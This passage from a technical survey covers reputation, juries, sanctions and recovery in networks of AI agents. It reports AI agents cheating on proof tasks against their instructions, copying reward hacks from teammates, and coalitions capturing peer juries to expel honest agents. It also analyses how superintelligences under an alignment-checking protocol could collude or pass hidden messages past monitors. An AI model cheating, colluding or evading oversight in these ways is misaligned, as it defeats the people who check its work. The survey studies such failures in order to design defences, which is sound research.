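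The largest groups probably did coordinate, though. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, 73% of which were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never active again.

On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings had no evidence of a real transaction, neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Requiring a proof would not help unless somebody checked it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that claimed a proof of payment came from suspected reviewers, the same proportion as among ratings with no evidence.

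The designers of ERC-8004 did not intend the raw average to measure trust. They expected users to choose which reviewers to count and other services to calculate better scores, but Xiong and colleagues found that the necessary ratings of reviewers did not yet exist. If a network used the current averages as voting weights, people could buy votes for a few cents each. Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, checking payments, and limiting the influence of each funder instead of each account.

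### Payments as evidence

A network can look at what agents have paid for instead of asking for ratings. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates scores from payments already on public blockchains. Its data cover 66 million payments by automated buyers over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent. The researchers worked at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of these payments. Circle would benefit if agents' reputations came to depend on such payments.

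Anduin adapts maximum flow. Trust starts with the providers a buyer has already paid, flows to other customers of those providers, and then to new providers those customers have paid. Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service $4. A second customer has paid $8 each to the translation service and a new provider, and a third has paid $1 to each. Under plain maximum flow, the new provider scores 4, because the buyer's own $4 payment limits the total trust. The version that Ramji and colleagues prefer counts the buyer's payment once for each customer who links the two providers, which raises the score to 8.

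When fake customers pay the attacker's own provider, the attacker loses only the transaction fees. But to connect with a real buyer, the fake customers must also pay providers that the buyer already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars this way can't raise its provider's score above m, however many fake customers it creates.

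They tested the method on 813 buyers who later paid a provider they had not used before. For each scoring rule, they calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to reach a given position in the recommendations for all 813 buyers. The standard rule in the comparison, collaborative filtering, counts how many customers of the buyer's existing providers have also paid the new one.

| Position the attacker wants | Cost under the standard rule | Cost under Anduin | Anduin's cost as a share of the buyers' spending |
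|---|---|---|---|
| First | $358 | $8,259 | 20% |
| Top five | $138 | $1,661 | 4% |
| Top 25 | $50 | $554 | 1.3% |

Anduin makes first place about 23 times as expensive, but the top five only about 12 times. It is nearly as accurate as the standard rule, ranking the buyer's actual next provider first in 22.8% of cases, compared with 23.2%. Plain maximum flow has the tightest limit on scores but ranked the actual next provider first in only about 5% of cases, because for most buyers several providers tied.

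The test calculated the attacks from past data, and nobody tried to deceive a working system. In absolute terms, $8,259 is also a small sum. Reaching first place for the largest buyer alone, which had spent $12,612, would cost $291. The true cost may be lower, because an attacker receives the services it pays for and may have a use for them.

The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't control any provider the buyer already uses, and that no honest customer has paid the attacker's provider. An attacker that offers a good service for six months before cheating breaks both assumptions. Anduin therefore makes it more expensive to fake a reputation but doesn't stop an attacker from abusing a real one. If a network used such scores as voting weights, an attacker could still buy weight for at least one dollar per point.

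### Peer ranking in Fortytwo

Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe a network that does use reputation to weigh its members' judgements. Each node, usually a language model on somebody's computer, answers the user's question and then judges random pairs of the other nodes' answers, with a short explanation for each choice. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these comparisons into a ranking. It gives each answer a quality value π, and assumes that answer i beats answer j with probability

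πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The network weights each comparison by the reputation of the node that made it, finds the values that best fit the weighted comparisons, and returns the top answer.

New nodes must pass tests in their chosen subjects. After that, a node's reputation depends on how often its comparisons match the final ranking and how often its own answers win. Inactive nodes gradually lose reputation. If a node's reputation falls below a minimum, it drops to zero and the node must retake the tests.

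Fortytwo also penalises mutual support. For each pair of nodes, it measures c, the share of rounds in which the first ranked the second's answer in the top half, and multiplies the weight of the support by

exp(−λ × max(0, c − threshold))

Larin and colleagues suggest a λ of 10 to 20 and a threshold 1.2 times the value expected by chance. With 35 nodes, the threshold is about 0.62. If λ is 10 and one node places another in the top half 90% of the time, the first node's support for the second keeps only 6% of its weight.

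This penalty catches careless accomplices, but it can also fall on honest nodes. An excellent node may deserve to be in the top half 90% of the time, and a judge who ranks it there that often looks the same as an accomplice. Accomplices who support each other in 60% of rounds avoid the penalty and can save their full cooperation for the one decision that matters.

A more serious weakness is that nodes earn reputation mainly by agreeing with the result. If attackers control one result, their reputations rise and those of honest dissenters fall, which makes the next result easier to control. The same thing can happen without an attacker. In the main test, 17 of about 35 nodes ran the same model, GPT-OSS 120B. If these nodes make the same mistake, they can push the ranking towards it and gain weight as a result. Larin and colleagues mention checking nodes against questions with known answers,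 but the formulas for updating reputation after entry don't include such checks.

On 198 graduate-level science questions, Fortytwo answered 85.9% correctly, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote among the same models. Reputation contributed little to this improvement. When Larin and colleagues removed the reputation weights, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points, or about three questions. It fell by 5.3 points when they removed the written explanations, and by 10.1 points when they removed the variation in how randomly the models chose their words.

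Larin and colleagues, who belong to the project, also report that reputation lets the network tolerate more than a third of its nodes being Byzantine. They give a lower limit for practical use, with accuracy above 70% when up to 30% of nodes submit random or hostile rankings. As with CP-WBFT, accuracy on questions is a different measure from agreement under attack. Their calculation that fake identities are unprofitable counts only the rewards that the network pays its nodes, so it does not cover an attacker who stands to gain $1 million from one manipulated answer.

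### Superintelligences that check each other

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) gives reputation a much larger role. It proposes a way to release future AI systems that surpass people at every mental task only if they are aligned, meaning that they share human aims. Under the protocol, several very different systems each run in isolation, with no contact with people. Each modifies itself until it can submit a proof that it is aligned, and the others judge the proof without seeing each other's verdicts. A system is released when it has a high reputation and several other systems with high reputations have accepted its proof.

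The protocol looks for the largest group of systems in which every pair agrees often enough, and treats that group's majority view as the truth, so no person decides which verdicts are correct. Systems gain reputation when they match that view and lose reputation when they don't. Negozio compares this to a professor whose students claim they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Honest students will agree, while liars who never discussed it probably won't.

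The proof that this works assumes that honest systems make independent mistakes on fewer than half of the items they judge, and that any pair with a dishonest member agrees on exactly half of all items, as if by tossing a coin. If each honest system errs 10% of the time, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. With ten systems and a required agreement rate of 70%, judging 500 items identifies the honest group with a probability of over 99.5%.

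Negozio assumes the coin-toss figure without proving it. The justification is that isolated systems can coordinate only on the truth, because there are countless possible lies and only one truth. But a verdict has only two options, accept or reject, and a dishonest system can simply accept everything. Two systems that do this always agree, which is more often than two honest ones do. They don't need to communicate to settle on this policy, because it is an obvious choice for systems that all want to be released.

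Suppose six of ten systems accept every item, the other four are honest, and half of all items are valid. The six agree with each other every time and with the honest systems only half the time. They form the largest group, so the protocol treats their verdicts as true and lowers the reputation of the honest four.

Even a minority that accepts everything can help invalid proofs pass. Suppose four of ten systems accept everything, the other six are honest, and 80% of items are valid. An honest system then accepts 74% of all items, so it agrees with the four 74% of the time. This is above the required 70%, so all ten end up in one group. An invalid proof from another system already has four of the six votes it needs for a majority, so it passes if at least two honest systems wrongly accept it. The chance of this is about 11%, compared with 0.1% if only the six honest systems voted.

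Systems may also agree on falsehoods unintentionally, since today's models share many errors and response habits. Negozio assumes that the superintelligences will be different enough from one another to avoid this, but leaves open how to achieve that diversity.

The isolation is not complete either, because each system can read the proofs and requests that the others submit. Negozio addresses hidden messages by destroying any system that sends one and richly rewarding whoever reports it. The paper argues that if nobody detects a message, nobody has received it. But an accomplice could read a message and not report it.

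As an extra safeguard, Negozio suggests running several separate groups and having each group's successful candidate check the others' records. A single aligned candidate could then prevent the release of a misaligned one, but if every group has accepted everything, there may be no aligned candidate.

Mixing in proofs with known flaws would expose systems that accept everything. But someone would have to write flawed proofs that a superintelligence could not recognise as tests, and Negozio leaves people out of the process partly because they may not be able to follow the proofs at all.

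## Judging and removing dishonest agents

In September 2026, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*. They asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agents could post on a public board, message each other and read a shared library of every proof that an automatic grader had accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents solved 37 problems honestly in about an hour. Then one agent found a way to get false proofs accepted, others copied it from the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34.

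Nine percent of the agents dismissed the rules outright, and another 5% cheated after first refusing. One agent saw others cheat without consequence and concluded that the threat of punishment in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Most agents (62%) never noticed the fraud. The remaining 24% resisted without being told to. One audited the library and warned three others, some organised a boycott, and some demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheaters. Their complaints went to an address that nobody checked until the run was over. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, notes that the resisting agents also lacked the tools to stop the cheating themselves.

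A vote among 100 agents can tolerate 33 Byzantine ones, and only 14% of these agents cheated. But the agents did not vote on the proofs. The grader alone decided, and they had no way to overturn its decisions. To remove a bad proof, or the agent behind it, a network needs a procedure with six steps.

1. Detect. An agent or a program notices that something is wrong.
2. Report. The agent that noticed tells somebody who has the power to act.
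3. Gather evidence. The network collects signed messages, logs and test results before anyone can alter them.
4. Judge. A program, a jury or a person decides whether the accused agent broke a rule.
5. Sanction. The network cancels the bad work and warns, suspends or expels the offender.
6. Appeal. Somebody who did not make the decision can reverse it.

The whistleblowers detected the fraud and tried to report it, but the other four steps did not exist.

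### Detecting fraud before others copy it

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how much a warning helps. Coding agents, which could see their teammates' work, received problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. An agent could act honestly by accepting the failure or reporting the test, or dishonestly by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

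When one of six teammates had cheated and nobody commented, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. One warning in the team chat, naming the faulty test and the rule, reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to two. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 30% were cheating after three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings.

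Warnings mostly failed once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the record listed the teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the record carried no label. An extra line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats early, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

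A network should keep new work out of shared memory until it has passed a strict check. Vaid recommends hidden tests for this purpose, but did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading. The size of the problem depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. Agents that vote on firewall rules may still have a similar weakness if they treat earlier approvals as precedents.

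### Making reports worthwhile

An agent that reports fraud helps the whole network but may itself end up worse off. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a simulated market in which 18 self-interested agents traded goods and could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering their own. As the run went on, more and more agents that always cheated joined. In one version, an agent could pay one point to file a complaint. If an adjudicator upheld the complaint, the offender paid five points and the victim received three. Otherwise, the accuser paid two more.

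A victim therefore gained two points by winning and lost three by losing, so a complaint was worth filing only if its chance of success was above 60%. An honest victim should have expected to win, because the adjudicator checked complaints against a public record of trades. Yet agents rarely complained, and honest agents earned 852 points on average, compared with 1,209 in a market with no enforcement. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. The payments were also flawed because a witness who was not the victim, like the whistleblowers in the DeepMind study, would have paid the fee and received nothing.

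The best version, which scored 1,556 points, prevented cheating instead of punishing it. A neutral program carried out both halves of a trade, so neither side could take the other's goods without handing over its own. Fixed code that blocks forbidden actions has the same advantage in a voting network.

Reporting can also expose an agent to retaliation. In the simulated town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied, offenders later targeted the agents that had reported them. A network can hide the accuser's name from the accused but still record it, so that it can penalise agents that repeatedly file false reports. Each report should also go to more than one recipient, because a dishonest host can ignore genuine complaints and uphold invented ones.

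### Evidence that a program can check

Some offences don't require a jury. If an agent signs two conflicting votes, the two signatures are enough evidence, and fixed code can suspend the agent as soon as anyone submits them. The agent's owner may be innocent, since someone could have stolen the key, but the agent has to stop voting either way.

It is almost as easy to show that a proof is false, if the check is strict. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service in which AI agents write Lean proofs and an independent verifier checks them. The verifier confirms that the theorem and every definition it uses are unchanged, rejects proofs that have gaps or assume anything beyond three standard axioms, and then runs the proof through Lean's core checker. A failure shows that the proof is invalid, but not that its author meant to deceive, because honest agents also submit broken proofs. Fixed code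 can therefore retract the proof at once, but expelling the author for fraud requires a judgement about intent.

Most offences in a network like the firewall panel are of this less certain kind. When a reviewer approves a dangerous rule, investigators can give the same evidence to a clean copy of that reviewer. If the copy also approves the rule, the cause is more likely a weakness in the model or a poisoned log, and expelling the reviewer would fix neither. If the copy rejects the rule every time, somebody may have tampered with the original reviewer.

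Collusion is even harder to detect, because no single agent may see enough of it. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had several students' agents each ask a professor's agent about one day of the week, so that an adversary could combine the replies into the professor's full calendar. Each request looked ordinary, and the professor's agent disclosed free times and named appointments in every run. Chugh and colleagues propose that every agent keep a signed record of its conversations that nobody can alter unnoticed, so that an investigator could later uncover such schemes by comparing several agents' records. The records would show what each agent sent and when, but not whether it was true.

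### Peer juries in the second DeepMind study

*AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, a paper that Google DeepMind posted on 4 December 2026, reports what happens when agents can enforce rules. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, the study again had 100 agents work on 71 Lean conjectures in more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. Most of the agents ran Gemini 4 models.

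With the governance tools switched on, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof tested and expelled every offender. They punished no honest agents in those tests, and nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other. Without the tools, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. In the September run, 34 of the 71 accepted proofs (48%) were false, which is within this range.

These results suggest that resistance like that of the September whistleblowers can succeed when agents have a way to act on it. They come from a field where a program can determine whether a proof is valid, so they are weaker evidence about how well agents would judge a colleague's vote on a firewall rule.

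The system failed when dishonest agents coordinated. Peer juries, which were groups of agents drawn from the network, decided whether another agent had broken a rule. A coalition of about half the agents took over these juries and used them to remove honest members. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better. EconoTimes does not report how large the juries were or who appointed the independent ones.

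A simple calculation, separate from the study, shows why half is such a dangerous share. Take a jury of seven, drawn at random from a large network, that decides by majority. The coalition's jurors vote together and the honest jurors always reach the right verdict. If the coalition makes up a share s of the network, its chance of holding at least four seats is

C(7, 4)s⁴(1 − s)³ + C(7, 5)s⁵(1 − s)² + C(7, 6)s⁶(1 − s) + s⁷

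For a coalition of 30%, the four terms are 9.7%, 2.5%, 0.4% and 0.02%, which add up to about 13%. For a coalition of half the network, the total is exactly 50%.

As with random committees, a larger jury helps against a minority coalition. With 21 jurors, the 30% coalition captures the jury only 2.6% of the time, but a coalition of half the network still succeeds half the time. Enlarging the jury from seven to 21 raises a 60% coalition's chance of capture from 71% to 83%.

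Real jurors also make honest mistakes, which may include a reluctance to convict. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had agents govern a simulated fishery by writing laws as code and voting on them. When there were too few fish for everyone, the agents readily drafted laws to remove members but often voted those laws down. The same law passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent it would exile immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. The agents facing exile had done nothing wrong, so jurors may be less reluctant to expel a cheat. Still, it seems wise for a network to set the penalty for each offence before any case arises, so the jury decides only whether the offence took place.

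### How wrongful expulsions build on each other

When a coalition expels an honest agent, the coalition's share of the remaining agents grows, and so does its chance of capturing the next jury. The table shows this for a coalition of 30 agents in a network that starts with 100.

| Honest agents expelled | Coalition's share of the network | Chance of capturing the next seven-member jury |
|---|---|---|
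| 0 | 30% | 13% |
| 10 | 33% | 17% |
| 20 | 38% | 24% |
| 30 | 43% | 35% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% |

After ten honest agents are expelled from a network of 100, the remaining 90 can tolerate only 29 Byzantine agents. A Byzantine coalition of 30 can then block the network's decisions or split it, depending on the quorum, without having recruited anyone.

If there is no penalty for false charges, the coalition can keep filing them. The first expulsion takes about eight charges on average, and all 40 expulsions take about 180, which a group of agents could file in minutes. A rule that members lose the right to accuse after two failed charges offers limited protection, because the 30 colluding agents can still fail 60 times between them, about enough for the first ten expulsions.

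A limit on the number of expulsions works better. A network of N agents with b colluding members stays within its fault budget after x wrongful expulsions as long as

x ≤ N − 3b − 1

For 100 agents, the limit is nine expulsions with a coalition of 30 and 39 with a coalition of 20. The operator doesn't know the coalition's true size, so b has to be the largest coalition the network should survive. Once the limit is reached, the juries lose the power to expel until somebody outside the network has reviewed the cases. Expulsions for conflicting signatures need not count towards the limit, because a captured jury cannot forge the signatures. Each correct expulsion raises the limit by two, because it reduces both N and b by one.

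The network can also keep its quorum at 67 when members are removed. After ten wrongful expulsions, splitting the network would require 44 of the remaining 90 agents, far more than the coalition has. But blocking decisions would require only 24, so the coalition could stop every decision.

### Sanctions short of expulsion

A suspended agent can come back, so a mistaken verdict does less harm. Another version of Ng and Shen's market had an automatic regulator that first warned an agent that cheated too often, then fined it two, four and six points, and finally barred it from trading for three rounds. The penalties eased after two rounds of good behaviour. Honest agents earned 1,288 points, slightly more than without enforcement, but each version was run only once, so the difference could be chance.

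Ng and Shen adapted this system from *Institutional AI* (2026), in which the whole scheme is published in advance, including the ways an agent can regain good standing, and every step is recorded in an append-only log. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes something similar for agents that contract with each other. The other parties restrict an offender's permissions in proportion to a verified breach and restore them once the offender has remedied it.

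It is unclear how much such penalties deter an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later behavior. Penalties do not deter an attacker who has hijacked somebody else's agent, because the owner pays the fines and loses any deposit. A hijacked agent needs to be suspended immediately and given a clean copy of its software and a new key. Warnings are also too slow when an agent has signed conflicting messages, since a single repeat could help split the network.

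Removing offenders achieves little if they can easily return. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), a group of robots controlled its own membership through programs on a blockchain. In one experiment, two new Byzantine robots arrived whenever the group removed a robot, so the removals sharply increased the number of Byzantine members. At that rate, a network of 100 agents that correctly expelled ten of its 30 offenders would gain 20 new ones, leaving it with 40 offenders among 110 agents, or 36%. A network therefore needs to make it hard for replacements to join before it expels anyone.

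### Supermajorities and appeals

Requiring more than four of seven votes makes it harder to expel an innocent agent, but it also lets the coalition protect its own members with fewer seats. If expulsion takes five votes, three colluding jurors can block it. An appeal to a second, newly drawn jury involves the same trade-off, because the coalition must capture both juries to expel an innocent agent but only one to save a guilty agent.

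| Votes needed to expel | 30% coalition: innocent agent expelled | 30% coalition: guilty member escapes | 50% coalition: innocent agent expelled | 50% coalition: guilty member escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of seven | 13% | 13% | 50% | 50% |
| Five of seven | 2.9% | 35% | 23% | 77% |
| Six of seven | 0.4% | 67% | 6% | 94% |
| Four of seven, twice | 1.6% | 24% | 25% | 75% |

Against the 30% coalition, a network that allows an appeal expels fewer innocent agents and lets fewer guilty ones escape than one that uses a five-vote rule. The appeal takes twice as many jurors, but only in cases that end in a conviction. While the appeal is pending, the network can suspend the accused but still count it as a member, which keeps the quorum and the coalition's share of the membership the same.

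No such rule helps against a coalition of half the network. The honest and dishonest halves are equally likely to fill any given set of seats, so the two chances add up to 100% in every row. A rule that better protects innocent agents therefore lets guilty ones go more often, by the same amount. To do better, the network has to bring in jurors from outside the group the coalition has joined, which may be why independent juries held up better in the DeepMind study.

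### Who appoints the independent jurors

If the network's members elect the jurors, a coalition with half the votes can block or decide the election, so the jury is not truly independent. If the operator appoints them, the jury is only as trustworthy as the operator. That may be acceptable inside one company, but in a network of several organisations it gives the operator the power of a central host, which can convict any agent it chooses.

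If a permanent police force has seven members and decides by majority, an attacker can control it by hijacking or bribing four of them. Infiltrating the wider network doesn't help the attacker control the force. If juries are drawn from the network's own members instead, an attacker would need about 50 of 100 agents to win half of all cases. Secretly drawing a new jury for each case from a large outside pool offers better protection. The pool should also run different models from the network's members, since an instruction that has fooled the members would otherwise probably fool the jurors too.

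Several organisations can share the task, as in the distributed version of the simulated town, where each names some of the jurors except the accused agent's own organisation. The others could still join forces against that organisation. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, argues more generally for giving different powers to different institutions, as markets do. One body could maintain the pool of jurors, another could run the draw, and the organisations' own nodes could carry out the verdict. An attacker would then have to capture more than one of them.

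Somebody still has to write the rules that the jurors apply, and Chugh and colleagues don't say who. Baronchelli asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach anyone with the authority to put it right. In an agent network, each member organisation could name a person to hear final appeals. Their workload should be manageable if fixed code handles conflicting signatures and invalid proofs, and juries have to stop after nine expulsions.

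## Recovering after capture: repairing or forking the network

Juries can expel offenders one at a time while the network still works. Once an attacker has enough votes to split the network or dictate its decisions, the honest members have to repair it or leave. A fork can be a hostile or accidental break in agreement, such as the split over whether request 41 was the grant or the revocation. It can also be a remedy, in which honest members deliberately copy the record, exclude the attackers and continue on their own.

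Repairing a captured network avoids a split but requires evidence of who the attackers are. Without that evidence, members can still fork the network, but everyone who relies on it then has to choose which branch to follow.

### Repairing a split

In the network of 100 agents with a quorum of 67, the 34 captured agents have just split the 66 honest ones into two groups of 33. A repair could go as follows.

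1. Halt. An agent that receives two conflicting certificates stops carrying out decisions and forwards both certificates to everyone.
2. Compare. Fixed code lists the agents that signed both certificates. Here these are the 34 captured agents.
3. Go back. The agents exchange their records and find the last entry that nobody disputes, number 40.
4. Remove. The network strikes the 34 culprits off the membership list and stops accepting their keys.
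5. Restart. The other 66 agents, with a new fault budget of 21 and a new quorum of 44, vote again on the waiting requests.

The second step is this simple only if both certificates come from the same leader. After a change of leader, an honest agent may have voted for the grant under the old leader and for the revocation under the new one, because the reports the new leader collected omitted the grant. The culprits are then the agents that helped certify the grant but left it out of their reports, so the network has to keep those reports as evidence.

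The third and fourth steps need their own vote because captured agents can lie about their records and honest agents may hold proofs against different culprits. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) describes a recovery procedure that handles both steps together. A leader proposes a list of culprits, with proof against each, and a record from which to restart. Only agents not on the list may vote, and more than half of them must approve. The proposed record must be the longest one that more than half of these agents' reports support.

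Like the slashing protocol of Budish and colleagues, the procedure relies on a second, longer limit on delays, perhaps an hour, which has to hold during the attack and the recovery. An agent treats a decision as permanent once it has stood for twice this limit without a conflicting certificate. With a one-hour limit, a repair can therefore cancel decisions from the last two hours but nothing older. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that a network can't avoid a rollback of roughly this length. If delays have no known limit, no protocol can guarantee a limit on how far back a repair goes.

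A simpler alternative is to let an administrator decide whom to remove and which decisions to cancel. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden object that these choices may be worth a lot of money, and that during an attack there may be no administrator whose decision every member would accept. As with a central host, these objections matter less inside a single company.

### How often the attacker can come back

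An attacker with more than 34 agents does not have to expose all of them. Suppose it holds 55 of the 100 and uses 34 to split the network. After the repair removes those 34, it has 21 of the remaining 66 agents, which is within the new fault budget. If it had started with 56, it would have 22 left, exactly enough to split the network again. Even if it had started with 66, it could not cause a third split, because the second would expose at least another 22 agents and leave it with ten among 44.

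These figures match the general limits that Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove for a network with the usual one-third fault tolerance. An attacker with less than five ninths of the members can cause at most one split, and one with less than two thirds can cause at most two. If the attacker has two thirds or more, honest agents may no longer be a majority of those that vote on the repair. An attacker of that size can also fill a quorum by itself, so it has little need to split the network.

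Removing the culprits also doesn't fix whatever made them vulnerable. If the attacker stole 34 signing keys through a flaw in the signing program, the other 66 agents probably run the same program. Before the network restarts, an engineer needs to find out how the attacker got in. Otherwise, agents that were honest during the first split may help cause the next one.

### Silence leaves no signatures

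If the 34 captured agents stop voting, the network stalls, but there are no conflicting certificates to compare, and a slow connection could also explain their silence. Accusations don't prove fault either, because when one agent complains that it heard nothing from another, outsiders cannot tell whether the second kept silent or the first is lying (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, *Vigil*, 2026).

*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025) shows when a network with the usual fault tolerance can identify members who stall it. Fewer than half the members must be hostile, and messages must be late less than half the time over any sufficiently long period. A suitable protocol can prove double-signing without either condition, even if all but two members are hostile.

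*Accountable Liveness* describes a way to identify hostile agents by counting how often others blame them. Whenever a round of voting makes no progress, each agent names the members it holds responsible. If messages arrived on time in that round, honest agents do not blame each other, so a majority cannot blame an honest agent. If messages arrived on time in at least 60 of 100 failed rounds, a majority can have blamed an honest agent in at most 40, so an agent that a majority blamed in 55 must be hostile. The full method first discards rounds whose list of blamed agents overlaps too little with the lists from other rounds. This guarantees that it finds at least one hostile agent, though it may not find all of them.

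An attacker is harder to catch if it withholds votes from only some members. Cheng and colleagues prove that nobody can distinguish a lone attacker that ignores up to f honest members from an honest agent that those members are falsely accusing. In a network of 100, an attacker could ignore 33 members without risk. Convicting on fewer accusations would be worse than letting it go, because many more honest members would be wrongly accused. In tests with 2% of messages lost, 91.2% of honest members were wrongly accused when only f + 1 accusers were required, compared with 0.002% when a majority was required.

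### Two protocols with built-in recovery

*Orcaella* (Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino, 2026) lets each recipient of a decision choose how much certainty to wait for. In one configuration, 99 members use a quorum of 77. A recipient can act on the first certificate, after two message delays, which is safe if at most 16 members sign conflicting votes. It can also wait two more delays while the members certify a checkpoint, a summary of the whole record up to that decision. An honest member proposes only one checkpoint for each position in the record, so two conflicting checkpoints would need 55 members to sign both. The slower path is therefore safe even if 54 members, more than half the network, sign both.

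When a member of an *Orcaella* network sees conflicting certificates, it halts and sends them to everyone as an alarm. The members then exchange all their certificates, using a broadcast method that works even if most members are hostile. They adopt the branch with the highest checkpoint and restart from there. Recovery preserves decisions that a recipient accepted on the slower path, but may lose those accepted on the faster path. Normal operation tolerates late messages, but recovery assumes that every message between honest members arrives within a known time limit.

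*Orcaella* doesn't expel anyone, and Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino acknowledge that culprits who stay in the network can fork it again after the restart. In the 99-member configuration, each fork provides proof against at least 17 members, and the operator has to decide whether to exclude them.

*BlueBottle* (Vander Vos, Sonnino and colleagues, 2025) makes removing faulty members part of the protocol. A core of about 100 members makes decisions, and a larger group of several hundred guards, which includes the core, watches for faults. A core of 101 tolerates 20 Byzantine members. If the core splits, the guards compile and agree on a list of at least 21 proven culprits and have the core exclude them. Even if 60 core members were hostile, removing 21 of them would leave 80 members, 41 of them honest. That honest majority can restart from the highest certified checkpoint.

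The guards handle silence separately. When a core member misses a deadline, guards accuse it, which starts a grace period during which anyone can clear the member by forwarding a valid message from it. The member goes on the list only if guards holding a majority of all deposits still accuse it when the period ends. This evidence is testimony, not a pair of signatures, so it is reliable only if messages arrive on time and honest guards hold more than half the deposits.

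These guards are less independent than outside jurors. The core must hold roughly five sixths of all deposits to keep checkpoints safe, so most of the guards' voting power belongs to the members they watch. Vander Vos and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an attacker can't disable recovery by targeting guards outside the core. But an attacker with half of all deposits could exceed the limits of both layers at once.

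The experiments on the two designs mainly measured their speed in normal operation, and the support for their recovery procedures comes from proofs.

### When most members are hostile

An honest minority can refuse to act on a vote it loses. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Sridhar, Zindros and Tse, 2023) uses this to preserve agreement even if 99% of the voting members are hostile, provided that messages arrive within a known time limit. The paper distinguishes the members that vote from the clients that act on the results, such as the production servers in the access-rights example.

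A client that receives a certified record forwards it to everyone and waits one full time limit. It accepts the record only if no conflicting record arrives by then. If one server receives the grant as number 41 and another receives the revocation under the same number, each receives the other's certificate before it acts, and both freeze.

But the servers may freeze at different points. One may have accepted the grant just before the conflict appeared, while another stopped at number 40. A hostile server can then claim to have accepted the revocation, and the server that stopped early can't tell which of the two is lying. To prevent this, the full protocol has voting members "bookmark" a record after one time limit, while clients wait for three time limits before they accept it. By the time an honest client accepts a record, every honest voting member has bookmarked it, so the bookmarks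 show where it is safe to restart.

An attacker with a majority can still freeze the network at any time, and only an outside process can unfreeze it. That process has to remove enough hostile members for the honest ones to be a majority of those that remain. It must also give everyone the public keys of the surviving members and announce truthfully that recovery can begin. The survivors then automatically exchange bookmarks, find the longest record that more than half of the bookmarks contain, and restart from it.

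Sridhar and colleagues suggest that automatic penalties or a community vote outside the protocol could remove the faulty members. Either way, members whose only fault was silence remain hard to identify.

The protocol can also fail to maintain agreement if more than a third of the members are hostile while messages are late. Freezing protects only agreement, not validity. If a hostile majority certifies the open firewall rule and never contradicts itself, clients see no conflict, so every server would wait the required time and then open its database.

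### Reducing the weight of an absent majority

Some networks let an honest minority recover without an outside process. *PREStO* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and Piliouras, 2019) describes one such mechanism, the minority fork, which was suggested for Ethereum. The honest members start their own branch, on which the attackers do not vote. The protocol treats the attackers as offline and gradually reduces their weight on that branch until the honest members hold enough of the total weight to reach decisions again.

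Suppose 40 honest agents leave 60 hostile ones, all with equal weight, and decisions need more than two thirds of the total weight. The honest agents can decide once the absent agents' weight falls below 20. If the protocol cuts that weight by 10% a day, this takes 11 days. The attackers could keep their weight by voting on the honest branch, but if they also vote on their own branch, they sign conflicting votes that expose them. If they abandon their own branch for the honest one, the fork gains the honest agents nothing, and they have to find another way to exclude the attackers.

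The mechanism can itself cause a split. If a broken connection separates two honest groups of 50, each treats the other as absent. At 10% a day, both groups pass the two-thirds mark on the seventh day and start to certify decisions independently. Weights therefore have to shrink slowly enough for people to repair any ordinary outage first, which also slows recovery from an attack.

Leonardos and colleagues consider a minority fork impossible in permissionless blockchains, which let anyone add to the record. In Bitcoin, for example, a new branch can't reduce an attacker's computing power, so the attacker can point the same machines at the new branch at any time.

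### Steem and Hive

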